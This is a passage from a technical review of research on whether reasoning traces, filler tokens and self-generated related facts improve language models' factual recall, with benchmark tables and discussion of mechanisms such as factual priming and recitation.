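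That training seems to matter. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested three ordinary chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped with some combinations of model and dataset but not others. Taking the most common of 32 direct answers helped even less. When a model gives the correct answer only occasionally, some wrong answer is usually more common and wins the vote.

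Several studies compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and also found little difference. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports similar accuracy on TriviaQA for 32-billion-parameter models of both kinds, including Qwen3 with its thinking mode on and off. However, Qwen3 still wrote an ordinary chain of thought with thinking mode off, so that comparison was between long and short traces. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that smaller reasoning models were no more accurate than ordinary ones on the factual questions in SimpleQA and FreshQA, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 was. Most of these comparisons involved separate models, and the reasoning models' additional training may have changed more than their use of traces.

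### Knowing more or declining less

Accuracy can also change because a model becomes more or less willing to answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested six models with reasoning on and off, using 800 questions from SimpleQA, the original version of SimpleQA-Verified. They told most of the models to say "I don't know" unless they were sure of the answer. They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made those two models decline over 80% of the questions.

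The table gives the share of all questions each model got right, the share it attempted, and its accuracy on attempted questions, which is the first share divided by the second. Each cell shows the result with reasoning off, then on.

| Model | Correct | Attempted | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 44.6% → 56.3% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 97.4% → 62.7% | 15% → 35% |
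| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 41.7% → 70.5% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 60.5% → 72.2% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 80.9% → 33.3% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 52.6% → 36.5% | 8% → 9% |

GPT-5's score doubled, and greater willingness to answer explains little of the gain. The share of questions it attempted rose by 12 percentage points, while the share it got right rose by 21, so it must have corrected many answers that were wrong before or recalled facts it had previously declined to give. GPT-5 mini also got more questions right, even though it attempted far fewer than before.

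Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by almost 10 points, but the gain is hard to interpret because the model also attempted many more questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted was about the same as before. Much of the gain could come from questions it would have answered correctly without reasoning if it had attempted them. Qwen3-8B's score, in contrast, may understate the benefit of reasoning. The score did not rise, but with reasoning on, the model attempted fewer than half as many questions and still got almost as many right.

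Models differ in how often they decline to answer. When Epoch AI asked the plain questions from SimpleQA-Verified, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has added a note telling the model that this is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. A comparison of reasoning on and off needs a similar prompt to measure recall.

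Even when refusals don't affect the results, the net change in accuracy combines gains on some questions with losses on others. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared Qwen3's thinking and non-thinking modes question by question on TriviaQA and found that thinking also turned some correct direct answers into wrong ones.

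### Results for newer models

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of models from the facts they can recall, has the broadest comparison, covering 30 pairs of models or modes with and without thinking. Thinking improved accuracy in 18 of the 30 pairs, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. The results ranged from a loss of 11.0 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to gains of 14.6 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The study attributes the losses largely to models declining to answer more often when they think, so the average probably understates the effect on recall.

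How long a model should reason to recall a fact is less clear. Zhao and colleagues found that once a model was reasoning, having it reason longer seldom helped. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved by over 6 points when its reasoning limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the lower limit had often cut off its reasoning before it finished, and raising the limit to 2,048 brought no further improvement.

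DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, gained only 1.2 points over its direct score on SimpleQA-Verified at its middle setting, High. Nearly all of its 12.9-point gain came from the top setting, Max. Most of the gain also came from Max on a Chinese counterpart of the test, where Pro scored 75.8% with reasoning off, 77.7% at High and 84.4% at Max. The settings differ in training as well as in trace length. DeepSeek trained Max with longer contexts and a weaker length penalty, so the model may have learned to make better use of a long trace.

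For the strongest models of late 2026, published results mostly compare amounts of reasoning. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 77%, 78% and 79% at its three highest settings. Those figures suggest that it gains little from still more reasoning, but not how it would do with none. For some models, outsiders cannot run the comparison at all. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions have lists of facts as answers, gives no baseline for Google's Gemini 3 models because they do not support answering without thinking. (Calderon and colleagues did report such results for Gemini 3 Pro, in a study from Google Research.)

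### Which questions gain

Questions that combine several facts can gain a lot. On FRAMES, a set of mostly multi-hop questions, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5's score rose from 14.6% with reasoning off to 64.9% with it on, though the model had declined to answer three quarters of the questions with reasoning off. Writing down intermediate answers would be expected to help with such questions. But complexity does not reliably predict the gain. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that the complex questions in SimpleQA-Verified benefited more than the simple ones. In *ListQA*, thinking consistently helped more with simple lists than with complex ones, where the model also has to recall details about each item.

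How hard a fact is to recall seems to be a better guide. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which sorts its questions into tiers of difficulty, thinking helped most on the medium-hard tiers and not at all on the hardest. Thinking can add little on easy facts because the model can already give them directly, and the hardest facts are probably missing from its weights. The same reasoning would explain why a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing on trivia, even though Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, gained the most.

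## Extra computation from text without relevant content

Researchers separate the benefit of a trace's extra positions from the benefit of its content by replacing the trace with filler text unrelated to the question, such as a row of dots, the numbers from 1 to 300, or a stock phrase repeated many times. If the model still does better with filler than when it answers directly, the content of its traces can't fully explain their benefit.

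### What a meaningless token adds

Suppose a question has 20 tokens and the model has 32 layers. To answer directly, the model computes 20 × 32 = 640 vectors before it chooses the first token of the answer. With 100 dots after the question, it computes 3,840. Although the dots themselves carry no information, the vectors at their positions can combine information from the question and the earlier dots at each layer, and the model can then use those vectors to choose the answer.

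*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) suggests that these extra vectors could give the model a richer representation of the question, for example by attending to it in different ways. The dots are all the same token, but the model can use them for different computations because it has information about their positions.

Filler, such as a string of dots, has to come after the question to help. Because attention only covers the current token and earlier ones, the model's computation at dots placed before the question can't use the question. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) confirmed this on several tasks, finding that filler helped when it came after the question but not when it came before.

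The extra positions might give the model more chances to look up the answer to a factual question. One SimpleQA-Verified question asks when Mary Engle Pennington joined the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Her name comes before the honour in the question, so the vectors at her name cannot reflect which event the question is about. The vectors at filler positions can combine the person and the event.

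### Width without depth

Extra positions let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so in a 32-layer model that chain runs through 32 layers, however many dots follow the question.

Tokens that the model chooses can also add depth. The last layer's output determines each token, which then enters the first layer at the next position. With $L$ layers and $M$ tokens before the answer, the longest chain of sequential steps is $L$ if the tokens are fixed in advance and up to $(M+1)L$ if the model chooses them. For 32 layers and 100 tokens, that is 32 steps versus up to 3,232.

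Fixed filler should therefore help with problems that split into many independent pieces, but not with problems where each step depends on the result of the previous one. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed this benefit on a problem called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 00.

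To answer directly, the model has to check every set of three in one pass. With filler, it can use each dot to add one pair. At the dot for 73 and 27, it gets 90, and in the next layer it searches for an input that brings the total to 00 and finds 10. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on this task. On lists of 12 strings, it got 100% right with dots and 66% without them, which is close to chance.

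Adding a polynomial number of filler tokens cannot take a transformer outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, the class of problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Pfau and colleagues explain that a circuit of this kind can simulate a transformer, and that the filler makes the circuit larger but no deeper. On standard assumptions, a transformer with filler therefore cannot solve problems such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, which it can solve by writing a long enough chain of thought.

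Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that an idealised transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ if it has enough filler tokens. Their construction generalises the trick with the dots. If a problem involves $k$ variables that each range over an input of length $n$, the construction uses $n^k$ filler tokens, one for each combination of values, and checks the combinations in parallel. To solve problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, they had to run some layers repeatedly, which adds depth.

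Filler also increases the range of problems a transformer can solve. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved this for transformers that compute with limited numerical precision. In their experiments, a two-layer transformer needed filler to learn to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that such results hold under a range of assumptions about the architecture, but that depth and precision still determine how much a transformer with filler can compute.

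Single-hop recall doesn't seem to need a long chain of steps, so the limit on depth may not matter much for it. But the proofs don't explain why recall would need more width, because they concern problems whose inputs can grow without limit, while a recall question, such as one about a king of Nepal, is short.

### Filler in place of a trace

Gekhman and colleagues tested filler on factual recall with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced each trace the model had written with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% with direct answering to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

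With its own traces, the model scored about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and 57% on EntityQuestions. Meaningless text therefore produced most of the single-try benefit, including roughly three quarters of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified. It may have produced the entire gain on EntityQuestions, because the 57% leaves out 39 questions and the score for all 1,000 could be as low as 54.7%.

Gekhman and colleagues compared different lengths of filler using Ω, which mostly reflects results over 50 to 100 tries, and filler of every length did worse than the model's own traces. The content of a trace may therefore matter most for answers that the model hardly ever gives directly.

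Some of the gain from filler could come from the reasoning mode. The model might answer better in this mode because its developers trained it more that way, whatever the trace contains. A control used a trace with a single "Let me think." Both versions use the same mode and the same words, so they differ only in length. The repeated version did consistently better on both sets of questions. The difference between them measures the effect of length better than the rise from 20.6% to 26.2%, which includes any benefit of the mode.

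This control has a weakness. The single phrase may do worse partly because a three-word trace is much shorter than the model's usual traces and therefore unfamiliar. But a phrase repeated hundreds of times is unfamiliar too, so it is unclear which version the unfamiliarity favours.

Adding more filler improved results on SimpleQA-Verified, with small fluctuations, until the input reached 2,048 tokens. Results then got steadily worse at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

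The Pennington question is the team's example of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly answered 2019 when it answered directly. With reasoning on, it gave the correct year, 2018, though its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it had no tool to run. It also gave 2018 after the repeated phrase, but got the year wrong when the phrase appeared only once. The trace contained no facts that could have served as cues, so extra computation is a natural explanation. However, one example is weak evidence, because if the model gives 2018 and 2019 similar probabilities, it will sometimes produce this pattern by chance.

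### From no benefit to some benefit

In 2023, the evidence suggested that filler did not help. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight multiple-choice tests and replaced its chain of thought with dots, up to the length of its longest real chain of thought. Accuracy did not rise on any test and fell slightly on some, including TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions.

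The most informative of the eight was AQuA, a set of algebra problems. A real chain of thought raised accuracy from 28% to 43%, while dots did not improve it. On the other seven, a real chain of thought added less than 5 points or lowered accuracy, so there was little benefit for filler to reproduce.

Goyal and colleagues suspected that ordinary models had never learned to use the extra positions. They trained models from scratch on text with a special pause token inserted at random points, then fine-tuned them on each task with 10 or 50 pauses before the answer. Their 1-billion-parameter model beat an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a given text. Pauses also helped on WebQuestions and Natural Questions, which test factual recall.

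When the team introduced pauses only during fine-tuning, the gains were smaller and appeared on about five tasks, and performance on grade-school mathematics got worse. For each task they report the better of the two pause lengths, which slightly biases the results in favour of pauses.

Pfau and colleagues also found that models have difficulty learning to use filler. Their model solved 3SUM with dots only if half of its training examples wrote out the sums of all the pairs, which are independent of one another. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on longer lists, no better than when it answered directly. When it was trained on chains of thought in which each step depends on earlier results, as in ordinary reasoning, what it learned failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. They concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but that larger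 ones might learn to use it if natural text contained enough examples of the right kind.

Some recent models benefit from filler text without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without a string of numbers between the problem and the answer. The numbers went up to 300 for 907 fairly easy competition problems and up to 100 for 600 generated arithmetic problems. The table shows accuracy without filler, then with it.

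| Model | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% → 51.0% | 46.8% → 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% → 46.1% | 43.2% → 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% → 53.3% | 53.2% → 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% → 29.1% | 25.0% → 26.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% → 20.4% | 15.7% → 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% → 18.4% | 15.0% → 14.2% |

The small changes in GPT-4o's and GPT-5.1's scores are within the range of chance. Gemini 3 Pro improved on the competition problems but lost 21 points on arithmetic. When Greenblatt repeated the arithmetic problem ten times instead of adding filler numbers to the prompt, Gemini's score rose to 68.3%, so a longer prompt alone can't explain the loss.

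Greenblatt also tested whether the benefit came from the prompt's explanation that filler would follow to give the models extra space to process the problem. With the explanation but no filler, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% on the competition problems, about the same as with neither. With filler but no explanation, it scored 50.4%, so the benefit came from the filler tokens themselves. Dots and lorem ipsum worked about as well as numbers.

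It is unclear why newer models can use filler. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that models may learn this implicitly when developers train them to write long traces. That can't be the only way, because Brauer and colleagues found gains in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had no reinforcement learning for chain of thought. In Greenblatt's tests, repeating the problem already helped Claude 3 Opus, which predates built-in reasoning modes.

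### What models compute at filler positions

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have public weights, so Brauer and colleagues could examine what happens inside them. They used four tasks and placed dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer. These are the results for DeepSeek V3, without filler and then with it:

- Adding a number to one recalled fact, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", rose from 54% to about 72%.
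- Adding two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, rose from 21% to 24%. (Kimi K2 gained more, from 27% to 36%.)
- Giving a letter from a recalled name, such as the last letter of the capital of an Indian state, rose from 61% to 70%.
- Solving a chain of simple equations rose from 31% to 61%.

The answer position received information about the question partly through the filler positions, which themselves attended to the question. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the answer position's attention went to the question at layer 40. Adding filler reduced this to 3–4%, and 13–18% went to the filler.

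Brauer and colleagues examined what the filler positions contained using the logit lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into vocabulary tokens as if it came from the last layer. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, one fact was readable at the early dots and the other at later dots, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In the tungsten and carbon example, that would mean 74, then 6, then 80. Without filler, the two facts were harder to read and not clearly separated.

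The model may not use a number that researchers can read from its vectors. To test whether it does, the team paired questions that added the same number to different facts. They then ran one question with the other's cached states, which hold what attention needs from earlier positions, swapped in at the filler positions only. If the model didn't use the filler positions, the swap should not favour the other question's answer. With 100 dots, that answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. The model could still read its own question, which may be why it did not switch more often.

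The swap also worked on individual facts. When the model had two facts to add and 50 dots as filler, swapping only the 12 positions where one of the facts was readable had 93% of the effect of swapping the whole filler. Swapping the other 41 positions had little effect.

The pattern fits the theory that filler adds width. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order with or without filler, but at more positions with filler. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

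We can learn less from these experiments about why filler would help a model recall a single fact. The largest gain came on the equations, where the prompt supplies every number and the model has nothing to recall. When DeepSeek V3 got the sum of two facts wrong, both facts were still readable at the filler positions but the sum was not, so the model had retrieved the facts but failed to add them. Filler may therefore have helped mostly with the arithmetic, especially since facts like Mozart's age at death are easy to recall. However, the two facts were easier to read when filler was present, which is the best hint that filler also helps retrieval.

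Most other evidence on filler also concerns arithmetic. Greenblatt notes that the competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic and that filler might help only with that. The test with "Let me think." is the most direct evidence that filler improves recall in a model not specially trained to use it, but Gekhman and colleagues ran it on only one model.

### Different fillers, different results

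How well filler works can depend on the text used, although different harmless fillers worked about equally well for Claude Opus 4.5 in Greenblatt's tests. This dependence suggests that filler does more than allow extra computation, since otherwise any harmless text should work about equally well. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler, including counting, digits of pi, Fibonacci numbers and lists of animals, fruits or colours.

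The most helpful kind of filler text varied with the model, the task and the prompt. On four-digit multiplication, the fillers that hurt Qwen3-235B most when the prompt included no worked examples were among the most helpful when it included ten. Every kind of filler helped the model on a task that involved counting variables in computer code, but none helped it on multi-step arithmetic.

Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication without filler, but close to zero when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. With these lists, the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. A low score after filler can thus reflect a change in how the model replies rather than in what it can compute.

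The team also tested 13 models with one kind of filler, the numbers from 1 to 100. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about 10 points on both multiplication and arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7 points on multiplication and none on arithmetic, and GLM-5 had no significant gain on either. A null result with one filler is weak evidence that a model can't benefit from any filler. For example, counting didn't raise Qwen3-235B's multiplication score, but some other fillers did.

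Baherwani and colleagues also tried to teach Qwen3-235B to use filler. Reinforcement learning made the model strongly prefer some kinds, such as colours and fruits, but produced no lasting advantage from filler in later tests. Fine-tuning on examples did not work either. These results make it less obvious that training a model to reason would also teach it to use filler.

Their result that fits least well with the idea of extra computation comes from a multiplication experiment. They prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before the filler, including the question. The model could then no longer use those positions to work on the problem, but the benefit remained. They suggest that it may have come from the way filler redistributes attention or shifts the position of the answer.

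Similar side effects could explain some of the gain in factual recall. Repeating "Let me think." hundreds of times allows more computation, but it also moves the answer further from the question and changes what the answer position attends to. The control with a single phrase rules out a simple preference for the reasoning mode, but it can't separate the effect of computation from these side effects. Preventing the filler tokens from attending to the question would help separate them, because any remaining gain could not come from processing the question at those positions.

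## Related facts as cues for the answer

Filler of every length did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash's own traces, so the content of the traces probably helps too. Gekhman and colleagues read the traces and found that the model mostly listed candidate answers, recalled facts related to the question, or planned searches it had no tool to run, with few chains of deduction. Of the three, the related facts seemed the most likely to help.

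They propose that related facts in the context make the correct answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. In self-retrieval, the model produces those facts itself. Ma and Hewitt give the example of Australia's capital, which a model may recall more easily if it first goes through major cities and purpose-built capitals. Such facts don't imply that the capital is Canberra, so they would work as cues rather than as steps in a deduction.

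### Why a related fact could help

A model learns a fact from passages that also contain other facts. A passage that names Canberra as the capital may also mention Sydney and Melbourne, but a question asking for the capital of Australia mentions neither. Writing related facts first makes the model's context more like the passages it learned from. When given a passage from the right Wikipedia article, the strongest models tested on WikiProfile produced many facts that they failed to give when asked directly. The text a model writes before answering may be a rough substitute for that passage.

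Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, attribute the benefit of intermediate text to how training data is organised. A document usually covers a few closely related things, so a model often sees some pairs of facts together and never sees others. They proved that an idealised learner that sees only two neighbouring variables in a chain at a time can only guess when it predicts one variable directly from a distant one, but gets closer to the truth when it goes through the variables in between.

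They also trained small transformers on data from networks of 100 variables and never showed them certain pairs of strongly related variables together. Writing down intermediate variables improved the models' predictions for these pairs, but only when each training sample covered a small neighbourhood of the network. The models chose their own intermediate variables and predicted about as well as they did when the researchers supplied the ideal ones.

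The proof covers questions like "What is the climate of France's capital?", where the model has to combine facts from different documents. It doesn't cover single-hop questions, because some document states the whole fact. A weaker version of the argument may still apply to them, because the wording of a question may rarely occur near the answer in the training data, even if both often occur near the same related facts.

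### Averaging over traces

A simple formula gives the chance of a correct answer when the model writes first. If $q$ is the question, $a$ the correct answer and $c$ a trace, then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, c)$$

The formula averages the model's success rate over all the traces it could write, weighting each trace by how likely the model is to write it.

Suppose a model is right 5% of the time when it answers a question directly. When it writes first, it recalls a useful fact in 60% of its traces, which raises its chance of answering correctly to 50%. In the other 40% of traces, the chance stays at 5%. Writing first therefore leads to a correct answer 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32% of the time, more than six times as often as answering directly.

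This gain shows that a model's direct answers differ from the average of its answers across the traces it might write. The model writes each trace from its own weights, so the trace adds no new information about the world. A perfectly coherent predictor, whose probabilities never contradict one another, would already have taken into account everything it might write, and its direct answers would also be correct 32% of the time.

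*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of an answer as a sum over reasoning traces and notes that this differs from the model's probability without thinking. To make the two equal, a model would have to take account of all its possible traces in a single pass over the question. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes intermediate text as useful when going straight from question to answer is harder to model than going from question to text and from text to answer. Recall can meet this condition without any deduction, if the question easily brings up a related fact and that fact easily brings up the answer.

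Turning reasoning off also changes the prompt, which could still account for some of the gap. The formula also holds for any text that raises the chance of a correct answer, including filler, so it isn't evidence that facts are responsible.

### Testing the facts without the rest of the trace

To test the facts separately, Gekhman and colleagues reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces to lists of facts, using prompted models for each step:

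1. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted complete factual statements, such as that Reykjavik is the capital of Iceland. It left out isolated names, plans and interpretations of the question.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed statements that only repeated information from the question.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed statements that gave away the answer. It did this for both the correct answer and the answer the model had actually given, since the two could differ.

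They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the questions again with these lists. With reasoning on, the list replaced the reasoning trace. With reasoning off, the list appeared in the prompt, and the model could ignore it if it was unhelpful. They included the test with reasoning off because a bare list of facts doesn't resemble the traces the model learned to write, while using information in a prompt is a familiar task.

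A list of facts also gives the model more positions to compute on, so the researchers compared it with filler of similar length. With reasoning on, they repeated "Let me think", and with reasoning off, they repeated a sentence stating that the context contained no factual information.

The facts produced considerably higher pass@k than the filler, with reasoning on or off. They worked better with reasoning on, and in that setting they matched the full traces on EntityQuestions with far less text. Gekhman and colleagues report in Google Research's summary of the study that the short lists of facts recover most of the gain from reasoning.

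### What the filters leave in

The filters removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the answer could remain on the list. For a question about who wrote a certain novel, the list might say that the same author wrote another one. The model could pick the name from the list without recalling anything. To check this, the researchers ran a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer, and tested the resulting lists with reasoning off. The model did worse than with the original lists but considerably better than with filler, so copying a name explains only part of the benefit.

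Even the stricter filter can leave in facts that point to the answer. If the model identifies the right author early in a trace, it may then mention that author's birthplace and prizes. Those facts would help a model that reads them later, even though they did not help find the author originally. The experiment therefore shows that the facts in a trace can help recall, but not that the model first found the answer through them.

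The filters may also make some lists better than the original traces. When a trace ended in a wrong answer, the filters removed the statements that committed the model to it, so the model could answer again. This could be one reason the lists matched the full traces on EntityQuestions.

A list of true facts about an unrelated subject would be a useful further control, because the filler differs from the fact lists in being repetitive as well as irrelevant. The filler used with reasoning off also includes a statement that the model has no information, which could affect the model's answers.

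Gekhman and colleagues also compared unaltered traces that recalled facts with the full set of traces. Accuracy was 30.2% for traces that recalled facts and 27.9% for all traces on SimpleQA-Verified, and 58.4% against 56.9% on EntityQuestions. The gains are modest, but differences in question difficulty can't explain them, because the comparison covers the same questions and averages the results for each one separately. Traces with facts may still differ in other ways, such as length.

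### Facts compared with extra computation

On a single try, filler alone produced most of the gain from a trace, adding 5.6 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 9.7 on EntityQuestions. The trace's content added between 1.0 and 3.5 points on SimpleQA-Verified and at most 3.2 on EntityQuestions. The exact amounts depend on how the model did on a few dozen questions that the scores for its own traces leave out. The figures for content cover everything in the traces, including lists of candidates, so they don't isolate the contribution of related facts.

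The content of a trace matters more when the model has many tries. Suppose a model never answers a certain question correctly after filler, but one in 50 of its traces contains a fact that raises its chance of a correct answer to 50%. Its chance per try is then 1%, which barely affects its single-try score, but over 100 tries it has a 63% chance of answering correctly at least once. Such rare cues would explain why the fact lists clearly beat filler in the pass@k results even though filler produces most of the single-try gain.

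The gain at high k can't be split exactly between the two mechanisms, because the researchers show those results only as curves. The mechanisms also overlap. On EntityQuestions, filler alone produced at least three quarters of the single-try gain, while the fact lists alone matched the full traces. For many questions, either extra computation or a few related facts may be enough.

### The tenth king of Nepal

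The study's main example of factual priming is the question about Nepal's tenth king. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed all ten kings in its reasoning trace. The researchers removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth, then gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off, and it answered correctly. When they gave it filler of similar length instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

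The facts clearly helped, but the model may have been using them to count through the kings in order. Texts about Birendra are more likely to mention that he succeeded his father, Mahendra, than that he was the tenth king. Once the count reaches Mahendra in ninth place, the model only has to name his successor. If the model was counting, the question isn't single-hop for it, because it has to work out a position in the sequence before it can name the king.

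Language models can be much better at reciting a sequence from the start than at producing a part from the middle. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, trained GPT-2 to memorise Wikipedia passages and asked it for particular sentences by number. It got 34.5% exactly right, mostly first sentences. When it recited the whole passage before giving the sentence, it got 98.5% right. Shuffling the sentences during training worked about as well, but repeating the passages in their original order did not help. The researchers saw similar problems, and similar benefits from reciting, in models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

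Newer models show signs of the same difficulty. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested whether models could put US presidents in order. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made most of its errors in the middle of the longer lists, even when the prompt supplied the names. With extended thinking, it selected and ordered the presidents almost perfectly.

Shuffling the nine kings or leaving out Mahendra would test whether the Nepal example involves priming. If the model still named Birendra, the other kings would be working as cues and not just as the start of a sequence. EntityQuestions already provides better evidence for priming, because the fact lists also helped with questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, which don't come in numbered sequences.

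### Cues in human memory

The idea of priming comes from psychology, where Collins and Loftus proposed in 1975 that thinking of one concept spreads activation through a network of related concepts and makes them easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have a similar mechanism. This is only an analogy, because they measured the model's answers and did not look for spreading activation inside it. A language model can also use a cue more directly, since attention lets it read the words it has just written.

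In people, cues can also make recall worse. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, a review, reports that people recall more of a list when given the names of the categories its items belong to. But when given some of the items, they often recall fewer of the others than people who get no cues. This impairment occurs with general knowledge as well as with lists just studied. *Self-paced part-list cuing* notes that researchers first dismissed it as an artefact of the procedure, but that it has held up over five decades of experiments.

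*Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* describes three common explanations for why cues can impair recall. The cues may come to mind repeatedly and block the other items, they may lead people to suppress those items, or they may disrupt the order in which people would have recalled the list. Naming nine kings to elicit the tenth resembles these experiments, but it helped Gemini. The kings appeared in their natural order, so they would not have disrupted the order of recall. Blocking seems a more plausible risk for language models, since repeating a wrong candidate in a trace could make the model more likely to give it as the answer. False facts in the trace can also mislead the model.

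### Earlier methods

Researchers used model-written facts as cues before models had reasoning modes. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write up to 20 statements about each question. A second model, T5, then answered the question with each statement in turn, and they kept its most confident answer. They showed GPT-3 example statements that did not give the answer directly. For a question about how many wings penguins have, the example was that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird. T5's accuracy rose from 64% to 72% on everyday numerical facts and from 45% to 55% on grade-school science.

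This study also tested irrelevant text that was not repetitive, which Gekhman and colleagues did not. Random sentences from GPT-3 raised T5's science score by about 1 point on the questions used for development, compared with 10 points for relevant statements. On a test of general common sense, the random sentences lowered T5's score from 40% to 22%. The benefit therefore depended heavily on relevance. However, the cues came from a much larger model, so some of them may have supplied facts that T5 had never stored. Others, like the one about penguins, let T5 deduce the answer.

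In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had models write a passage about the subject from memory before answering the question. They compare this to a student asked for the tenth decimal of π, who has probably never read that it is 5 but can recite the digits and count. On Natural Questions, the method raised accuracy from 25.8% to 28.7% for Google's PaLM and from 31.5% to 35.8% for Codex.

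The comparison gives recitation an advantage, because each recitation answer was the most common one across 20 recited passages, while each direct answer came from a single attempt. On TriviaQA, voting accounts for the entire gain of UL2, another Google model. UL2 scored 48.7% when answering directly and 53.4% with voting, but the study's error analysis implies that a single recitation led to the correct answer only 45.7% of the time.

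The error analysis also shows that recitation worked mostly by putting the answer in the passage. Only about a quarter of UL2's correct answers followed a passage that did not contain the answer, and the model might have given some of those without any passage. Recitation can help a model recall facts it fails to give when asked directly, but its success is weak evidence for priming, which is supposed to help even when the text does not contain the answer.

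The model also has to recite the right passage for recitation to help. Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-2 questions about passages it had memorised and gave it a title to identify the passage. Reciting the passage first raised accuracy from 26.7% to 59.7% when the title was correct, but lowered it from 20.7% to 16.0% when the title belonged to an unrelated passage.

### Training a model to write cues

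*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang et al., August 2026) presents VAKE, a method that trains a model to write useful cue facts. The model writes short facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and an untrained copy of the model uses them to answer the question. The trained model's reward depends on how good that answer is, so training requires no examples of good cues. Because the copy's weights never change, any improvement from training must come from the facts it receives.

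In most of the experiments, both models also receive up to ten facts retrieved from documents, excluding any that contain the answer. The closest test of self-retrieval is closed-book and uses 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of multi-hop questions. The model that writes the facts receives only the question. Accuracy was 24.2% with facts it wrote before training and 30.0% with facts it wrote after.

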